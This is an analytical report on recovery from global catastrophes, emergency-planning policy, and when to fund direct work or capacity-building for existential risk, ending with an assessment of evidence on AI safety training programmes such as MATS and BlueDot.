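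Rodriguez points out that the calculation assumes each group's fate is independent of the others'. If there were a 1% chance that a single cause, such as a lingering pathogen, would destroy all 800 groups, the chance of extinction would be at least 1%, about 30 times her figure. Distance protects people from droughts and local wars, but much less from a disease that travellers carry. Rodriguez is also unsure whether groups would avoid one another for fear of infection and become too small to last.

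She calls the investigation a first step, and spent only five to ten hours on whether civilisation would collapse in the mildest case. She leaves out second catastrophes and long stagnation. The broader claim that humanity would eventually recover comes from 80,000 Hours, which reports that she puts the chance at 90% to 97% after a nuclear winter that killed between 90% and 99.99% of people.

### Rebuilding without easy coal and oil

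Humanity might survive a catastrophe but fail to recover. Industrial society developed using coal and oil that people could reach with simple tools, and they have already used much of it. Jebari thinks industrialising again without these fuels could be daunting. Denkenberger and colleagues list the shortage of accessible fuels and minerals among several reasons why recovery might fail. The climate might also be less stable than it has been for the past 10,000 years, and people might have lost the trust that large societies need.

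Survivors would have some advantages over the people who industrialised the first time. They would know that electricity and vaccines are possible, and they could salvage refined metal from ruined cities. They could also smelt iron with charcoal and use rivers to turn generators. But charcoal requires large areas of forest, the generators would have to be near suitable rivers, and a small population might not have enough specialists to keep them running.

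Jebari proposes equipping refuges with solar cells, hydroponic farms, small manufacturing plants, practical manuals and databases of scientific knowledge. The manuals may be the best value, because people could copy them cheaply and store them in many places. The advanced equipment would need spare parts, and a few hundred survivors couldn't make a new solar cell.

### Why likely recovery matters for priorities

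Suppose, with invented figures, that this century has a 10% chance of a catastrophe that leaves survivors and a 1% chance of one that kills everyone. If survivors have a 50% chance of recovering on their own, the survivable catastrophe adds 5 percentage points of existential risk, five times as much as the one that kills everyone. A project that halved the chance of failing to recover would reduce existential risk by 2.5 percentage points.

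If survivors would instead recover unaided 95% of the time, the survivable catastrophe adds only half a point, and the same project removes a quarter of a point. The disaster that kills everyone still adds a full point, so it is now the larger problem. Halving the risk of that disaster would do as much for humanity's long-term future as making recovery certain.

When recovery is likely, preventing a survivable catastrophe does less for the long-term future, though it still saves lives, as emergency food does. A manual on rebuilding industry loses most of its value, while a refuge keeps more if it would protect people from a disaster that would otherwise kill everyone.

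How far to follow this reasoning depends on the estimated chance of recovery. The chance of failure is more than three times as high at 90% recovery as at 97%. Doubt about an optimistic estimate also raises the average chance of failure. If a donor is 80% sure that the chance of recovery is 97%, but thinks there is a 20% chance that it is only 50%, the average chance of failure is about 12%, four times the optimistic figure. Sandberg's estimate that nuclear war would reduce humanity's potential by 7% is consistent with Rodriguez's range. The survey's 42% is consistent with that range only if the respondents expected most of the damage to come from something other than a failure to rebuild, such as worse values afterwards.

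### Planning for consequences and planning by hazard

80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* points out that governments have little reason to plan for a world in which almost everyone is dead and their country may no longer exist. They do plan for smaller disasters, and some of those preparations would help in larger ones.

An all-hazards plan covers the tasks common to most emergencies, such as warning people, sheltering them, treating the injured and keeping the government running. Agencies usually add instructions for hazards that need special handling, such as radiation. Planners can instead start with a particular disaster and work out what it would require. A general plan is more likely to help in an unexpected disaster, but a specific plan can include details the general one would miss, such as which laboratories can identify a new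 virus.

The OECD's *Strengthening national systems for managing emerging critical risks*, which compares Ireland, Israel, South Korea and the United States, shows weaknesses in both single-department and shared responsibility for risks. Ireland makes one department responsible for each risk in its field but has no standard procedure for new risks that cross departments, so no department may be responsible for some of them. Shared responsibility can also fail. An American official told the OECD that leaders may not want to take on a risk without funding for it. Israel combines the two approaches. Its emergency authority gives every ministry the same reference scenarios, and ministries must also plan for risks outside their explicit mandates.

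The OECD recommends a dedicated institution for identifying new risks, regular updates and clear ownership. It also recommends more exercises, which it found were not widespread. It judged how mature each country's system was, not how well the system performs in a disaster, and it says more countries need to be studied before anyone can generalise.

The size of the disaster planners prepare for may matter as much as the type of plan. In 2017 the Global Priorities Project observed that most pandemic planning dealt with modest outbreaks within one country. A flood plan can assume that neighbouring regions will send help, but in a global catastrophe those regions would need help themselves, so an all-hazards plan that relies on outside aid would fail.

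Most of the UK examples in the OECD's report concern single hazards. The government updated its Biological Security Strategy in 2023, with a responsible minister, regular exercises and a system for monitoring biological threats as they appear. That year it also set up a unit to identify risks from AI, keep a register of them and prepare for them.

### The American move away from all-hazards planning

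In March 2025 President Trump signed *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, an executive order that requires officials to review federal emergency policy. They must recommend how to "shift from an all-hazards approach to a risk-informed approach" for critical infrastructure, and how to move away from the all-hazards approach in preparedness and response. The order did not itself replace any of the policies it lists. NACo's *White House signs executive order examining state and local preparedness*, a summary for county governments, likewise says that the order produces recommendations and shifts no costs or duties to states and counties.

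The order also called for a resilience strategy within 90 days. The White House published its *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) about a year after that deadline and said it established a "risk-informed" posture (White House, 2026). A month earlier, however, a council that Trump had appointed to review the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had restated the agency's mission as protecting the country "from all hazards", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Disaster Policy Nerds Explain the Good, Bad, and Ugly*.

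These positions are more compatible than they seem, because FEMA can be responsible for every kind of disaster and still spend most of its money on the most likely or the worst. The order doesn't define either approach, but it calls for a national register that quantifies natural and malicious risks and informs federal budgets. That could direct money to where it does the most good for ordinary disasters, but the result for rare catastrophes depends on how the register handles dangers that nobody can measure well. If it left them out, a food plan that helps after several unlikely disasters might appear to have no value against any of them.

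The order also says that states, local governments and individuals should take on more of the preparation. The review council went further, proposing fixed criteria for federal support and direct payments to states within 30 days of a disaster (CBS News, *Trump-appointed FEMA Review Council proposes major redesign of federal disaster response role*, 2026). Many of its changes would need congressional approval, and some experts fear that states could not cope. Brown found that states still didn't know what federal support to expect (*FEMA's future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain*, 2026).

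Local capacity would be valuable if a catastrophe disabled the national government. But no state has much reason to pay for research on resilient foods, since nearly all the benefit would go to people elsewhere.

### Whether preparation weakens prevention

The objection that civil defence could make nuclear war more likely also applies to resilient foods, and Denkenberger and colleagues tried to quantify this risk. They doubt that leaders about to launch missiles would think about food supplies in countries that weren't targets. They are more concerned that governments might build more weapons if people feared nuclear winter less, because Mikhail Gorbachev said that research on nuclear winter was one reason the Soviet Union reduced its arsenal.

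Research on nuclear winter raised the expected deaths from a nuclear war roughly tenfold, from hundreds of millions to billions. Arsenals then shrank by about 20% during the Cold War, which would have reduced the damage from a war by perhaps 10%. Because such a large increase in fear reduced the danger so little, Denkenberger and colleagues infer that resilient foods would lose only about 1% of their benefit by making nuclear war less feared. They used 4% in the survey version to allow for error, while Sandberg used 0.4%.

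The estimate relies on a single episode and could be too high or too low. The Soviet Union was also running out of money, so fear may have contributed less than the estimate assumes. On the other hand, the calculation covers only the number of weapons, so it would miss any effect on how willing leaders were to risk a war.

Only a large effect would cancel the long-term benefit, though. If resilient foods prevented 30% of the lasting harm from a nuclear war, war would have to become 43% more likely before preparation did more harm than good. With Sandberg's figure of 20%, the threshold is 25%. The threshold is lower if harm is measured in deaths, because food can't save people from blast and fire.

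The danger is greatest when the people who neglect prevention also receive the help. The executive order's promise to "End the Subsidization of Mismanagement" appears to rest on this idea. A state that expects Washington to pay for rebuilding has less reason to keep houses off a flood plain. The objection hardly applies to natural disasters such as volcanic eruptions, because a food plan can't make them more likely.

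## Direct work and capacity-building: how timing decides between them

Planning, training, fundraising, recruitment and advocacy build capacity, which has value only through the direct work it later makes possible. A plan for feeding people without sunlight, for example, saves nobody unless someone builds the greenhouses and factories in time. The direct work has to come before the deadline, the date after which further work on a risk can no longer change the outcome. Someone who expects the deadline in 50 years has time to start with a long training programme, but someone who expects it in three years probably doesn't.

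### Five effects of timing

An hour of work on existential risk may do far more good in one decade than in another. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), describes five effects that explain why.

People are nearsighted about distant threats, which is a reason to wait. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may then discover that AI wasn't the main danger, that policy would have helped more, or that other researchers would have done the work anyway. She would have chosen better when the threat was closer. This problem is greatest for specific research and much smaller for money, political influence and committed supporters, because people can direct those at whatever turns out to matter.

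Course setting means working out whether a field is heading in the right direction and correcting it if it isn't. Earlier corrections are worth more because they improve more of the field's work. Ord imagines, for example, a movement that trains specialists in one risk when it should be training generalists.

Self-improvement covers lasting gains that need little upkeep, such as a degree or a better-run organisation. These gains are also more useful when they come early, because there are more years to use them. Ord thinks it is particularly important to lower the chance that an organisation or movement collapses.

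Growth increases the labour available later. Money invested at a few per cent a year buys twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruitment can make a movement grow much faster, by more than 10% a year, until the people most likely to be interested have joined. Ord thinks an extra hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work.

Serial depth is a reason to start direct work early. Some research may have to be done in sequence, just as builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. Ord is less certain of this effect than of the other four. The business examples he knows of suggest a head start of a couple of years at most.

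Ord concluded that people should put more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, and more into research on specific risks in the decades after that. This advice depended on having plenty of time. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and 2050 among leading AI researchers. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, and that work on growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much. These figures are judgements, and he suggested that quantitative models might improve on them. His decade ended in 2024, so even on his schedule the balance should by now have moved towards direct work.

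### A break-even point

Suppose one unit of labour can do one unit of direct work now, or can go into training that produces m units of direct work after L years. If the deadline has the same chance h of arriving in any year, the later work has a (1 − h)ᴸ chance of coming in time. The expected amount of useful work from training is therefore

m × (1 − h)ᴸ

and training is the better choice if this is more than 1.

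If the yearly chance that the deadline arrives is 10%, a programme that triples the available work after four years (m = 3, L = 4) yields 3 × 0.9⁴, or about 1.97 expected units, nearly twice the 1 unit from direct work. If the yearly chance is 30%, the programme yields about 0.72 units, so direct work is better. The two are equal when the yearly chance is about 24%.

The table gives this break-even chance for other programmes. Above it, direct work does more.

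| Later work per unit invested | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 units | 18% | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| 3 units | 42% | 24% | 10% | 5% |
| 10 units | 68% | 44% | 21% | 11% |

The speed of capacity-building matters a great deal. A programme that triples the work in two years can remain better than direct work at a higher yearly chance of the deadline arriving than one that multiplies the work by ten in ten years. Even Ord's hundredfold return, if it took 25 years, would be less effective than direct work once that yearly chance passed about 17%.

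Tripling in four years means growing by about 32% a year. Capacity-building is better than direct work as long as this growth more than makes up for the expected yearly loss from the deadline. At 32% growth, that holds if the chance of the deadline arriving in a given year is below 24%.

The constant chance is a simplification that can mislead. If everyone knew that the deadline was exactly five years away, the four-year programme would yield its full three units. If the deadline were three years away, the programme would yield nothing, however large m was. A group that knew the date could build capacity first and switch to direct work just in time, but switching late is risky when the date is uncertain.

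### Diminishing returns, later knowledge and work in sequence

In the simple model, one option is better for every unit of labour, so a group should put everything into it. With diminishing returns, a mixture can be better. Suppose a group has ten units of labour, and doing twice as much good takes four times as much direct work. With the same tripling programme and a 10% yearly chance of the deadline, the group should spend about 1.8 units on direct work now and the rest on training. Some direct work is worth doing early because the first units do the most good and the deadline may come within four years. At a 20% yearly chance, the group should spend about 7.6 units on early direct work, and above 24% it should spend all ten.

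Better knowledge later, by contrast, favours training. Suppose half of today's specific research is on the wrong problem, but only a quarter would be in four years' time. A unit of later work is then worth 1.5 times as much, and the training programme yields the equivalent of 4.5 units instead of three. The break-even yearly chance of the deadline rises from 24% to 31%, so training would be slightly better even at 30%. Some of this advantage comes from waiting, not from training. A group that trained nobody and did its one unit of work four years later would, on average, achieve more than by doing it now if the yearly chance of the deadline were below about 10%.

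When work must be done in sequence, there is again a reason to begin early. Suppose a safety method needs three stages of research that take two years each, however many people work on them. If the first stage starts now, the method will be ready in six years. If the deadline has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the method has a 53% chance of being ready in time. If the group spends four years training researchers first, the chance falls to 35%, even if the training triples the number of researchers. A small team could begin the first stage while others train, which is better than either extreme as long as the team doesn't choose the wrong problem.

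### When to spend money

A donor can also build capacity by investing money and giving it away later. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to do far more good* illustrates this with $1,000 invested at 5% a year, which grows to more than $125,000 after 100 years and about $17 million after 200. The economist Philip Trammell has studied how quickly a donor should spend given such growth.

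Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, starts from a standard result for a single spender. The best fraction of the remaining budget to spend each year is

(rγ − r + δ) / γ

where r is the yearly return on investments, γ measures how quickly the value of extra spending falls, and δ is the yearly rate at which the spender discounts later benefits. A donor who cares equally about people at all times can still have a positive δ. Sempere (2021), in *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*, includes in it the yearly risk that an existential catastrophe occurs, that somebody seizes the money, or that its holders come to want something else.

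If r is 5%, γ is 2 and δ is 1%, the donor should spend 3% a year. Raising δ to 10%, perhaps because of a near deadline, raises the rate to 7.5%. When γ is 1, the rate equals δ, so the same change raises it from 1% to 10%. If γ is low enough, the formula gives a negative number, which means no best plan exists, because waiting longer would improve any plan and a donor who kept waiting would never give.

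Most donors share a field with others, and Trammell mainly asks what they should do when some are more patient than the rest. He analyses two funders with fixed budgets who pay for the same public good. In the equilibrium he focuses on, the impatient funder pays for everything up to a certain date and the patient funder pays for everything afterwards. The impatient funder has an advantage because she can spend quickly and leave later needs to the patient one. A patient donor surrounded by impatient ones may therefore be right to give nothing for years. If that donor holds only a tiny share of the total, a law that forced charitable funds to pay out a minimum each year would be almost as bad for him as losing all his money.

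This argument for saving is strong when a problem will still be there in a century, but weak for a risk with an early deadline, since there may be no later period for the patient funder to cover. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) suggest a compromise in which a fund pays out when a good opportunity to shape the long-term future arises, such as the phase before advanced AI is widely deployed. The fund's managers would have to recognise that phase while there was still time to spend the money well.

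*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* argues that donors should compare saving their money with giving it to poor people now. If poor people received $10 billion now and invested it at 7% a year, they would have $8.68 trillion by 2126 without any foundation holding it for them. The comparison matters less for existential risk, because many of the people who stand to benefit don't exist yet, so nobody can give them the money and let them decide.

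Saving is also different from capacity-building. *Patient vs urgent longtermism*, a forum post, points out that most of what longtermists call spending pays for research, career development, books and recruitment, in the hope of bringing in more resources later. A donor who accepts the whole case for patience might therefore spend quickly on training and save little.

Sempere's model allows for this by including people as well as money. A movement can invest its money, spend it on direct work or spend it on recruitment. Its members can do direct work, recruit others or, in one version, earn money for the movement. If the movement is sufficiently patient, the number of members and the shares of them who recruit and who do direct work all settle at constant levels. Spending on the two activities grows at different rates, so nearly all the money eventually goes to one of them. If it goes to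 recruitment, that is because people have become much scarcer than money. Sempere calls this state "Ponzi-esque", but the movement can still have many members doing direct work.

The result applies only in the very long run and to a movement whose members are all alike. Sempere also says that the model leaves out a movement's ability to lower δ by reducing existential risk, and research that makes later work more efficient. Those omissions make the model a poor guide for the choices here. It did change his and Trammell's view of one kind of capacity, members who take jobs in order to donate. They now expect these members to become less useful, compared with members who do the work themselves, as a movement's wealth grows.

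### Spending on AI safety

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model in which the deadline is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). A single funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk and decides each year how much to spend on research and how much on influence over whoever builds AGI. The rest earns a return.

Spending adds to a stock of research or influence, with sharply diminishing returns. In the default settings, the yearly change in research is

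x⁰·³ − 0.03R

where x is the year's spending on research and R is the existing stock. Doubling the spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research, and 3% of the old research becomes useless each year. Influence has even steeper diminishing returns and loses half its value in less than three years. It also becomes more expensive as other people compete for it. Research and influence together determine how well prepared the world is, and preparedness determines the chance that AGI goes well. That chance follows an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps most in the middle and little at either end.

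The model scores a plan by multiplying the chance that AGI arrives in each year by the chance that it goes well if it arrives then, and adding up the results. It discounts later years by 2%, mainly because some other catastrophe might happen first. The funder starts with $4 billion, which grows by 20% a year at first and by 8.5% later. If AGI arrived in 2022, the chance of success would be 25% in the "easy" case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard one.

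The table shows roughly what share of its money the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030. Two cases have ranges because Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures for them in different places.

| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

At the time, funders were spending at most about 3% a year. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best plan raised the model's measure of success by 2% to 39%, and the gain was largest when AGI was likely to come soon.

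In the hard case, a distant deadline favours saving. The funder has little money and a difficult problem, so it is on the flat left-hand end of the curve, where a bit more preparation hardly helps. It does better to let the money grow until it can buy enough preparation to reach the steep part. If the deadline is too close for that, the funder has to spend quickly, even though the spending is unlikely to help much.

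In an earlier forum model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate never exceeded 5% a year, even with an early date for AGI, though the post's author says outright that the model is wrong. Cook and Corlouer give no value to money left over after AGI arrives, which pushes their rates up. When they allowed for uncertainty about nearly all their inputs, the best constant rate fell to between 4% and 6%. That still supports spending faster than funders did in 2022, but much less strongly than 35% would. Their main model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he thought about some of them for as little as five minutes.

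Some of the spending in this model is capacity-building, because the stock of research includes trained researchers. Cook and Corlouer's second model is closer to the distinction between direct work and capacity-building. In it, the funder has a growing stock of capacity, such as people, skills and trust, and can use it up on direct work that helps immediately but soon goes out of date. After two years, 37% of that work is still useful. Capacity grows by 40% a year at first and later by 20%.

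At first, the funder should use up no more than about 3% of its capacity a year if the median AGI date is 2040 or 2050, and 5% to 10% if it is 2030. In all these cases, the heaviest spending begins only after the most likely year for AGI. This follows from the same comparison as the break-even rule. Waiting is still better if capacity grows by 20% or more a year and the chance of AGI falls more slowly than that. But waiting means being badly prepared in the most likely year, and it depends on growth rates that a field may not be able to sustain.

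### Inputs that events have overtaken

Cook and Corlouer used Metaculus, a forecasting site, as their guide to AGI dates. Its median in October 2022 was 2040. That median has since moved to the early 2030s, so the left-hand column of the table is now a better match than the middle one. They also fitted the dates to a curve that starts at zero and on which AGI has very little chance of arriving in the first few years. They say a higher chance in those years would have meant more spending at the start.

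The funding estimate is just as dated. More than half of the $32.3 billion they counted as available to effective altruism was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed within weeks of the post's publication. Without his fortune, the total was $15.3 billion, and the share for AI would have been about half as large. In their sensitivity test, halving the funder's money cuts the measure of success by 31%.

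His fortune also made the growth rate look higher. They estimated that the movement's money had grown by 21% a year since 2015, from $10 billion, but the growth was about 6% without his fortune. In the model, slower growth and a smaller budget both tend to lower the best spending rate, while an earlier AGI date raises it. The published table doesn't show which effect is larger, so getting a current figure would require running the model again.

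A large reserve kept for the final months, when everyone can see that AGI is close, would be a poor substitute for people who already know the subject. Cook and Corlouer expected late research to depend very little on money, because only a few people inside the leading company might have the access needed to do it. In their settings, doubling research spending during a six-month warning would produce less than 4% more research. A warning in which the funder could spend a tenth of its money still raised the measure of success by 36%, but it also raised the best rate of earlier spending.

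### When capacity only builds more capacity

A group that keeps applying the break-even rule may never do any direct work. If the deadline has a 10% chance of arriving each year, tripling the workforce in four years is better than direct work, and the same calculation gives the same answer every four years after that. After five rounds, each original unit has become 243, and the expected yield is about 30 units. But there is an 88% chance that the deadline will have passed before the group has done any direct work.

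Wildeford (2015) named this danger in *EA risks falling into a "meta trap". But we can avoid it*. Wildeford accepts that if a donation to a malaria charity does a lot of good, a donation to a group that raises several dollars for malaria charities for each dollar it receives should do more, and recruiting people to run such groups might do more still. But Wildeford worries about taking this logic too far, and cites the journalist Dylan Matthews, who warned of a movement that becomes very good at expanding itself without being good at helping people.

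Each extra level also adds something that can go wrong. Advocacy for research, for example, depends on four later steps, from finding a funder to getting someone to act on the results. If each step has an even chance of success, the whole chain works about 6% of the time. Advocacy that achieves ten times as much as direct work when every step succeeds would then achieve only about 0.6 times as much on average.

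Ben Todd replied in *Why we need more meta* that Wildeford's arguments were good, but that people had begun citing them as a reason not to fund meta-charities at all, which he thought was the wrong conclusion. He added that most people who worked on such charities already knew the arguments. This is a fair answer to the donors he had in mind, since a danger of having too much of something doesn't show that there is too much now. It is less reassuring about the future, because people who know about a trap can still fall into it if their salaries and reputations depend on recruitment.

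The worry applies much more to some capacity-building than to the rest. The later post *Thoughts on the meta trap* explains that Wildeford and Todd were discussing the promotion of effective altruism in the abstract, in the hope that people would do good projects later. Training a virologist to detect engineered pathogens is also capacity-building, but she is only one step from direct work and is unlikely to spend her career training people to train others.

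A movement that has already reached most of the people likely to join has little left to gain from recruitment, so this is a natural point to stop. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, says movement building obviously can't always be better than direct work, and uses a model of people's awareness of a movement and their inclination towards it to examine when it is. In the example, suppose that the first four years of recruitment triple the workforce but the next four would multiply it by only 1.4. At a 10% yearly chance of the deadline, the second round is worth 1.4 × 0.66, or 0.92, which is less than 1, so the group should stop recruiting and start work.

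A group could decide on this point in advance, for example by agreeing to move most of its people to direct work once recruitment falls below a certain rate. It could also keep some direct work going throughout, which would make sense anyway because of diminishing returns.

### Growth that dilutes a field

So far, we have treated each recruit as equal in value to each founder. Ord warns that fast growth can make a movement noisier, change its core values, or make it more likely to collapse. The last two can destroy the value of existing members as well as new recruits.

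Suppose the training programme still triples the workforce in four years, but hurried selection reduces the average value of everyone's work to 60%. The three units become 1.8, and the break-even yearly chance of the deadline falls from 24% to 14%. If the yearly chance is 10%, the programme is now worth about 1.2 expected units. A slower programme that took six years to triple the workforce without any loss of quality would be worth about 1.6, so it is better in this case, even though the deadline has two more years to arrive.

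The advantage of going slowly disappears as the deadline gets closer. At a 30% yearly chance, the careful programme yields 0.35 units and the hasty one 0.43, but direct work yields more than either. On these figures, a near deadline is a poor reason to lower standards, because direct work is already the best option by the time the hasty programme yields more than the careful one.

A risk of collapse reduces a programme's yield, as an earlier deadline does. If the field has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, the original programme's yield falls from 1.97 to 1.82. That loss over four years is small, but the same annual risk would remove about a third of the value of a 20-year programme.

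### Direct work as a guide to capacity

People who have never worked on a problem may not know whom to train for it. Ord accepts that a field needs some specialist research early on to find out whether a risk is credible and which parts of it matter. Early results can also give a subject enough academic standing to attract other researchers, and a movement that stays abstract for too long will struggle to raise money or keep its members. He sees these as reasons to do direct work for the sake of course setting and growth, so he doesn't think they change his overall picture.

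A little early direct work can make training much more valuable by showing which skills are needed. Suppose a group has ten units of labour and can train either biologists or engineers, but only one of the two will be useful and it doesn't know which. If it guesses, the tripling programme yields 30 units with an even chance of being the wrong kind, or about 9.8 expected useful units after allowing for a 10% chance each year that the deadline arrives. Using all ten units for direct work now would be slightly better. But if two units of early direct work quickly showed which specialists are needed, the group could train the other eight correctly and expect about 17.7 units in total. The example assumes that a small project can settle the question, which is often untrue. When one can, the group needs to do some direct work before it can choose well between training and more direct work.

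The Global Priorities Project says that research into existential risks needs to be an early priority, because humanity may not yet know how to manage the risks from emerging technologies. This advice is closer to Ord's than it seems, because he makes an exception for early research that guides later effort, which would cover much of what people first need to learn about a new technology.

Direct work can also build capacity. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* observes that projects designed for advanced AI arriving early build up a research community, which could turn to other problems if AI took longer. Such projects are attractive to a group that doesn't know how much time it has, because they do some good either way. Forethought also warns against leaving all the slower work until later. For instance, a strong community of AI safety researchers in China would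 probably take a long time to develop and would matter most if AI came late. A group that didn't start until it was sure AI would come late would have lost some of the time needed to build that community.

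## What capacity-building has produced

AI safety is a useful field for studying the results of early recruitment, because people began counting its workers when there were very few. In 2017 a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI, and by 2025 over a thousand did, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, an 80,000 Hours guide for people choosing careers. In AI safety, capacity-building is usually called "field-building", and it includes recruitment, training, and the events, offices and grants that help people do the work.

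### How fast AI safety has grown

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives recent figures in full-time equivalents, so two people working half time count as one. He estimated that about 300 people worked in technical AI safety research in 2022 and 100 in other AI safety work, such as policy. For 2025 he estimated 600 and 500, so the total grew by about 40% a year.

The non-technical figures are especially rough. In the comments on McAleese's earlier count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), one participant found 21 fellows at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence but thought 5 was a good conservative estimate, because many also worked elsewhere. In a category of about 100 people, a few choices like that change the total a lot, so some of the fivefold growth may come from how people were counted.

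Some of the growth would have happened anyway. 80,000 Hours, itself a field-building organisation, attributes part of it to the surge of interest in AI that followed advanced language models, but doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without active recruitment. Funding also grew, from about $9 million in 2017 to more than $400 million from a single funder in 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Headcounts don't show how much each of these causes contributed. The 40% is therefore the wrong figure for the break-even rule for training, which counts only the later work that the training makes possible.

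A larger field does not necessarily mean less risk. 80,000 Hours says the AI industry is growing even faster than AI safety in both funding and staff, so the amount of safety work may have fallen relative to AI development.

### What participants say made the difference

Coefficient Giving, which funds many of the training programmes, surveyed people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Asya Bergal reports the 2023 results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Respondents listed the four biggest influences on their careers without being shown any options. Of 329 people, 60% named a programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding, a quarter named a university group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours.

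Bergal takes this as evidence that deliberate efforts change careers. It is some evidence, but the survey covered only people who had entered the field or seemed likely to, so it left out people who took the same courses and went into other fields. A person can also name several influences, so several organisations might each claim credit for the same career.

Individual histories show more of how capacity-building leads to direct work. Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and studied machine learning to prepare for AI safety work. In 2022 he got a grant to do AI safety work on the side, and in early 2023 he joined MATS, a research fellowship. There he concluded that nobody was testing AI systems for deception, and he founded Apollo Research to do it. He says Apollo would not exist without MATS. The path is clear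 in his case, though it took eight years, and Bergal chose the people whose stories she tells.

In an earlier MATS alumni survey, which 46% of alumni answered, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Combining those two answers makes the programme's effect hard to judge, since "possibly" could mean a 10% chance. In the same survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. Laura Thomas-Walters, in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, considers this perhaps the most significant finding, because people willing to do research unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field anyway.

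A later survey had 123 respondents. MATS (2026) describes them as skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact. According to the summary, alumni credited connections and credentials more often than skills, but improved skills rank first in the accompanying table, with 32 mentions.

The boldest estimate is for BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses with a staff of seven. 80,000 Hours reports that the courses have reached more than 7,000 people and that nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. If the courses made each of those people about 10% more likely to take such a job, they produced the equivalent of nearly 100 extra careers, or about 14 per staff member. But the 10% is an assumption. At 1%, the courses would have produced about ten extra careers, or 1.4 per staff member, and the choice between running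 courses and doing research would be much closer.

The figure of nearly 1,000 is also hard to reconcile with McAleese's total of 1,100. If both were right and used the same definition, around nine in ten people in the field would be BlueDot alumni. It seems more likely that McAleese missed many people or that BlueDot counts jobs he would leave out.

| Evidence | Sample | How it estimates what would have happened anyway |
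|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving survey, reported by Bergal | 329 people in or near the field | Respondents name their main influences |
| Earlier MATS survey, reported by Thomas-Walters | Alumni, 46% of whom replied | Alumni judge whether their work would have happened |
| MATS survey of 2025 | 123 alumni who chose to reply | Alumni name what helped them |
| BlueDot estimate by 80,000 Hours | Nearly 1,000 alumni with jobs in the field | The guide supposes a 10% effect |

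Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to the field, audited 17 AI safety training programmes and found that none had published a comparison with people who didn't take part. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. She noted that most of the programmes are small and short, and that their staff have no training in evaluation.

### Rejected applicants as a comparison

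A programme that rejects most of its applicants can use them as a comparison group. Suppose it scores applicants and admits everyone above a cut-off. The people just above the cut-off should be very similar to those just below it, so if their careers later differ sharply, the programme is probably the reason. If 60 of the 100 people just above the cut-off had AI safety jobs eighteen months later, compared with 45 of the 100 just below, the programme would have put about 15 more people into such jobs, even though its success rate for the admitted group would be 60%.

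Thomas-Walters recommends this method, called regression discontinuity. It could use old application scores and public career records, so it wouldn't disrupt anyone's training. It works best when differences in scores near the cutoff are mostly noise, which may well be the case. When a senior researcher reassessed 60 junior colleagues, the average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings typically moved by about a point out of ten. One of the two strongest performers was initially rated below average.

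MATS's 2026 selection process shows how awkward it could be to compare applicants on either side of a cutoff. About 2,200 people applied, and in the largest part of the programme a numerical score decided which 600 or so reached the last stage. Mentors' own rankings then decided who got the roughly 120 offers. With about 100 mentors, each had roughly one place to fill, so there were about a hundred separate cutoffs. Other programmes admit only 12 to 30 people at a time, so a study would probably have to pool several of them.

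A more serious objection came from someone who has rated applicants for ML4Good, another training programme. In their rough experience, the best three participants out of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and a comparison at the cut-off doesn't measure a programme's effect on those three. When another commenter raised a similar concern, Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points seem partly right. Funders could use the method to judge whether a programme should admit ten more people, which they often need to know, but not whether it should exist.

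Admitting some of the best applicants by lottery would answer that question better. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, objected that its mentors are volunteers who want to choose whom they work with, that results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and that artificial general intelligence may be only a few years away. He also said MATS mainly tries to get people into the field faster, whether or not they would have entered it eventually.

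The value of starting work sooner depends on how far away the deadline is. Six months is a little over 1% of a 40-year career, but about 17% of the working time left before a deadline three years away. So the same result would be nearly worthless to a funder who expects AI to arrive late, but quite valuable to one who expects it soon.

### Extra people and extra research

Even a perfect comparison of applicants doesn't show whether employers would otherwise have hired someone just as good. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a programme places 60 people in AI safety jobs and 40% of them would have found such a job anyway. That leaves 36 people who have such a job because of the programme. If employers would have filled 70% of those 36 jobs with someone just as good, the programme has added about 11 people's work. Thomas-Walters found no programme that had published anything on whether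 employers would have made equally good hires without it.

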